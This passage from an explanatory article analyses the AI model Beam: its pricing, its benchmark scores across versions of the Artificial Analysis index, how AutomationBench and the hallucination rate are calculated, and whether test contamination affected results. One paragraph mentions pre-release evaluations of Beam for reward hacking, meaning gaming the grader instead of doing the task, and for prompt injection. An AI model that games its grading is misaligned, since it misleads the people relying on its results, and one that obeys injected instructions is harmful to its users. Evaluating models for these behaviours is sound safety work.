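| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.15 | 0.50 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | 0.14 | 0.27 | August 2026 |
| Beam | not set | not set | October 2026 |

Reflection had not set a price when it released Beam's weights on 16 October. Its own hosted service was free during a public test period, and partners such as Baseten could set their own prices. Meta, by contrast, had priced Muse Spark Open from the first day but had not published how many tokens it uses per task. Neither company had published both numbers buyers need to calculate the cost of a task.

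DeepSeek V4 Flash preceded V4.1 Flash and has fewer than half as many total parameters, so its price is only a rough guide to what the newer model costs. Artificial Analysis listed GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash as proprietary in August, so customers may at first have had to buy access from Z.ai.

If Beam does generate 1.8 to 2.3 times fewer tokens than GLM-5.2, a host could charge about $7.70 to $10.30 per million output tokens and still match GLM-5.2's output cost. But output accounts for less than half of the total cost. Artificial Analysis puts GLM-5.2's average cost at about 46 cents per task, and 43,000 output tokens at $4.40 per million come to only 19 cents. Most of the other 27 cents must be for input tokens. Halving the output tokens would therefore save about 9 cents per task, or a fifth of the total, unless it also reduced the input tokens.

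Input prices therefore matter at least as much to a coding team as output prices. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens for input that its servers have already processed and saved, compared with $1.40 for new input. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, so a Beam host without a similar discount could easily cost more than GLM-5.2, even with shorter answers.

GLM-5.3-Flash's cheap tokens are a bigger threat to Beam than GLM-5.2's prices. GLM-5.3-Flash used 150 million tokens on the whole index, compared with 140 million for GLM-5.2, yet it costs only 9 cents per task. It also scored 57 on the index to GLM-5.2's 51. Even if Reflection's claim about compute is right, Beam would have to sell output tokens for about $1 per million to match GLM-5.3-Flash's output cost.

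A company that runs Beam on its own hardware pays for GPUs and electricity instead of tokens. Beam can run on fewer GPUs than GLM-5.2 because its total size is smaller, which the compute formula doesn't count. At two bytes per parameter, Beam takes up about 1 terabyte of GPU memory and GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5.

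## What independent tests found after the weights were released

Most of the outside evidence on Beam comes from Artificial Analysis, which scored the model on the day Reflection released the weights. Beam got 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked tenth among open-weight models. Eleven days later Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, and Beam has scored about 18 since then. The two scores are on different scales, so the drop does not mean that Beam got worse.

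Neither version of the index includes SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 or DeepSWE, so readers can't use it to check Reflection's scores on those tests. It does compare Beam with its rivals on other tasks under the same conditions.

### Which version each score belongs to

FutureSearch tracked Beam's score through the change:

| Date | Index version | Beam's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 4.3.2 | 30 |
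| 13 November | 5 | 17.7 |
| 24–25 November | 5.0.2 | 18 |

A separate FutureSearch article lists Beam eleventh of 12 open-weight models with a score of 18, which is from version 5. The same article also puts Beam's debut 16 points behind the leading open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 46. That gap must come from version 4.3.2, where Beam scored 30. The mix-up is easy to miss because the top open-weight model on version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also scored 46, 28 points ahead of Beam.

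The list that ranks Beam eleventh of 12 is probably a selection of open models, so the rank doesn't show that Beam is nearly the worst one available. Artificial Analysis has a main leaderboard that readers can filter for open weights, and a separate page with a curated set of open models. Beam's tenth place in October may come from the longer list, in which case the two ranks are not comparable.

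Older scores are even more misleading. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 at its July launch, third among all models. On version 5, 57 would put it one point behind the overall leader, but no model with released weights scored above 32 when that version came out.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave that score of 32 to two models, GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017. The label probably means 17 October, so this version is likely newer than the one on Reflection's scorecard. No model with released weights, Chinese or otherwise, scored higher.

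| Model | Version 5 score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | at most 32 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | at most 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | at most 32 |
| Beam | 18 |

The three upper limits depend on Artificial Analysis having tested those models on version 5 and counted their weights as released. Within these limits, GLM-5.2 could be well ahead of Beam, level with it or behind it. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model were scored at maximum effort. Beam's entry has no effort label, so if Beam has more than one effort setting, part of its deficit could come from being tested below the maximum.

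Posts about Artificial Analysis's October article placed Beam second among American open-weight models. That ranking is plausible for 16 October, the day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model to date. Beam may not have held second place for long, because on 20 November Artificial Analysis scored Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, at 20.

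### What version 5 measures

Artificial Analysis kept four of the ten tests in version 4.3, upgraded three, removed three and added two. The table shows the resulting nine tests, with the weights and task counts from the company's description of version 5.0.1.

| Test | Work | Tasks or questions | Weight | Private or held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
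| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research by typing commands | 70 | 15% | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge questions | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | No |
| CritPt v2 | Research problems in physics | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |
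| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |

The tests marked "yes" add up to 60 per cent, the share that Artificial Analysis says now comes from private tasks or held-out answers. A lab can't train on unpublished answers, although it can still train on similar tasks.

The tests in the index use different kinds of score, so Beam's index score of 18 does not mean that it solved 18 per cent of the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, for example, models receive an Elo rating, as chess players do. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. The best model in October had a rating of 1,812, which becomes about 66 per cent.

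Several of the heavily weighted tests are small, so luck in the choice of tasks affects the total. A rough estimate assumes that every task is pass or fail and that Beam passes 18 per cent of the tasks in each test. Its score on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science then has a standard error of 4.6 points, which the test's 15 per cent weight reduces to 0.7 points in the index. The standard error of the whole index is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, or about 1.3 points.

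The margin of error is about 2.6 points on Beam's score and about 4 points on a gap between two models. Beam's two-point deficit to Inkling 2 Mini could easily be chance, but its 14-point deficit to GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is too large for that.

### Why the AutomationBench score was higher outside

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether a model can do office work across simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Beam scored 39.3 per cent on the public part of the test, according to Reflection's model card, and reportedly scored 48.5 per cent on Artificial Analysis's version. Posts about the October article described agent workflows as one of Beam's strengths.

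Artificial Analysis uses different tasks. It runs 657 private ones from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support, and the model gets up to 50 turns for each.

The scoring rule may explain more of the difference. Each task has objectives and guardrails. If the model breaks a guardrail, it gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed.

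A task might have four objectives: update a customer's record, send an email, create a support ticket and notify a colleague. It might also have a guardrail against emailing customers who have opted out. A model that does everything except notify the colleague scores 75 per cent, but if it also emails a customer who has opted out, it scores zero.

If Reflection's 39.3 per cent counts only tasks that Beam completed in full, partial credit could easily produce the higher score. Let x be the average credit on the remaining 60.7 per cent of tasks, and suppose that the public and private tasks are equally hard:

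0.393 + 0.607x = 0.485

This gives x ≈ 0.15, so Beam would need to average only about 15 per cent credit on the tasks it did not finish. The private tasks could also be easier for Beam. Scoring one set of attempts under both rules would show how much each cause contributes.

A score of 48.5 would still be well behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which led AutomationBench-AA with 78 per cent in late October. The test would also contribute only about 2.4 of Beam's 18 overall points, because it has a weight of 5 per cent in the index. Beam's average over the rest of the index would then be about 16.

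### Terminal and coding work

The same posts described Beam as weak at terminal tasks, although it scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both results could be right, because Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is much harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models on the newer test in October with 67 per cent, so the test is not simply too hard for open-weight models. Companies choosing between downloadable models could not have used Kimi then because its weights were not yet public. But its score shows that a Chinese lab had got much further with long command-line tasks than a poor score for Beam would suggest was normal.

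In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition grades each code change on whether the software's maintainers would accept it. A change that works but fails any blocking check gets zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 28 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. If Artificial Analysis had already tested Beam, it must have scored 28 per cent or less.

This is a harder standard than SWE-bench Verified's, where a patch only has to pass the hidden tests. It's also closer to what a software team needs, because someone has to maintain the code. Beam's 80.9 on Verified doesn't imply that maintainers would accept four out of five of its changes.

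The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes evaluations that outside companies Gray Swan and Irregular ran before the release. Gray Swan's tests covered reward hacking, in which a model games the grading instead of doing the task, and prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions. Irregular tested Beam's hacking abilities. These evaluations matter to anyone who gives Beam access to real systems, but they don't help rank it as a programmer.

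### What the hallucination rate counts

According to the posts, Beam was wrong on nearly half of the knowledge questions. This may be a misreading of the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis reports for AA-Omniscience. On this test, a model can answer a question or decline to answer it. The hallucination rate is:

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

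Figures that Artificial Analysis published in August for a model called Agnes 2.5 Pro Beta show the difference between the hallucination rate and the share of all questions answered wrongly. The model attempted 45 per cent of the questions and got 17 per cent of all questions right, so it was wrong on roughly 28 per cent and declined 55 per cent. Dividing 28 by 83, the percentage it did not get right, gives about 34 per cent, close to the published hallucination rate of 33. The earlier Alpha version attempted 94 per cent and got 33 per cent of all questions right. It was wrong on about 60 per cent of all questions, but its hallucination rate was 88 per cent.

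The 48 per cent figure could be Beam's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, or it could be the share of all questions that Beam answered wrongly. If Beam answers a quarter of the questions correctly, the first reading means that it is wrong on 36 per cent of all questions (0.48 × 0.75) and declines to answer the other 39 per cent. The second reading means that its hallucination rate is 64 per cent, which would make it a much riskier source of facts. The first reading is more likely, because the hallucination rate is one of the test's main published figures.

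A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Agnes 2.5 Pro Beta's rate was less than half that of the Alpha version, but Beta answered only about half as many questions correctly. Version 5 of the index gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucinations, so a model that declined every question would still score 5 points.

### Tokens, time and cost per task

Artificial Analysis posted on 5 October that Beam looked unusually token-efficient. At that point, Reflection had given the company access to the model but had not yet released it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reprints the post and attributes this efficiency to Beam's small number of active parameters. That explanation is mistaken, because the number of active parameters does not determine how many tokens a model writes.

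Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Beam third-fastest by time per index task, behind GPT-6 Luna at 0.5 minutes and GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.2 minutes. Both OpenAI models were running at low effort.

Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed, so a short time can mean a short answer, a fast server or both. If Beam took 1.5 minutes per task, it would write 9,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, but 27,000 at 300 tokens a second. Measured against GLM-5.2's June average, Reflection's compute claim requires Beam to use no more than 18,000 to 25,000 tokens per task. Beam would be well below that limit at the slower speed and above it at the faster one, although the tasks have changed since June.

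The remark also compared Beam only with models of similar ability, and stronger models often get their higher scores by writing more. Agnes 2.5 Pro Beta used 50,000 output tokens per task in August, about twice as many as the Alpha version, and Artificial Analysis linked the increase to Pro Beta's higher score. Beam's speed is most useful to a buyer whose tasks are easy enough for a model that scores 18, because the tokens it saves matter little if the buyer has to rerun a failed task with a better model.

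Beam's cost per task is less clear. Reflection had set no price when it released the weights, and Beam is not among the four models that Artificial Analysis names as cheapest. Two of those four, K2 Horizon and Command A+, are listed at $0.00. K2 Horizon has 23 billion active parameters, almost the same number as Beam.

Beam also has to compete with DeepSeek's low prices. In August, Willison described a chart that showed DeepSeek V4 Flash costing about 2.8 cents per index task. If Beam used 20,000 output tokens on such a task, its host would have to charge less than $1.40 per million output tokens to undercut DeepSeek, even if input were free. Those tasks came from an older version of the index, so the $1.40 figure is only a rough guide.

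### Contamination or a different mix of skills

Beam's fall from tenth place to eleventh of 12 is small, and new competitors could account for it. Inkling 2 Mini and Tencent's Hy4 both scored above Beam in November. Hy4 had 35 points on 26 November but was not among the leading open models when version 5 came out. If the list had otherwise stayed the same and Beam had kept its place among the older models, these two would have moved it from tenth to twelfth.

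The new tests may also have lowered open-weight models' scores more than those of proprietary models. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. One possible explanation is that open-weight models had trained on the older public tests, an advantage they would lose on private tasks. If so, they should trail most on the private tests.

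The published results don't show that pattern. For each of five tests, the table compares the best overall score with the open-weight score that Artificial Analysis reported.

| Test | Private | Best score | Open-weight score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68 | 37 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 63 | 34 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 29 |
| CritPt v2 | Yes | 72 | 45 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 27 |
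| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46 | 28 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017) | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 67 | 67 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 0 |

The average gap is nearly the same on the two private tests (22.5 points) and the three public ones (20 points). The largest gap, on HLE-Diamond, is especially hard to explain by contamination because its questions are a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older public test that labs had plenty of time to train on.

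AA-Omniscience provides a more direct check. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions it had made public, along with some that had become too easy, and added new ones. Scores on the test's index fell by an average of 2 points, with a median fall of only 0.6. If many models had memorised the public questions, removing them should have lowered scores more.

The mix of skills tested fits the results better. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on general command-line tasks but trails by 29 points on scientific ones, although both tests are public and use a terminal. Science makes up a quarter of version 5 of the index, and most open-weight models scored below 10 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science. A model that scores 10 per cent on that test gets only 1.5 of the 15 index points available.

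This mix of tests probably put Beam at a disadvantage. Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and agentic work, and its own results showed Beam behind GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. Version 5 also dropped AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts. Beam may have done relatively well on it, since Reflection says Beam scores nearly as high as Qwen3.8-Max on a similar test.

Most of this evidence comes from other models, so contamination could still have affected Beam's scores. Artificial Analysis could check by comparing Beam's accuracy on the old public AA-Omniscience questions with its accuracy on private questions of the same difficulty. Clearly higher accuracy on the public questions would suggest that they were in Beam's training data.
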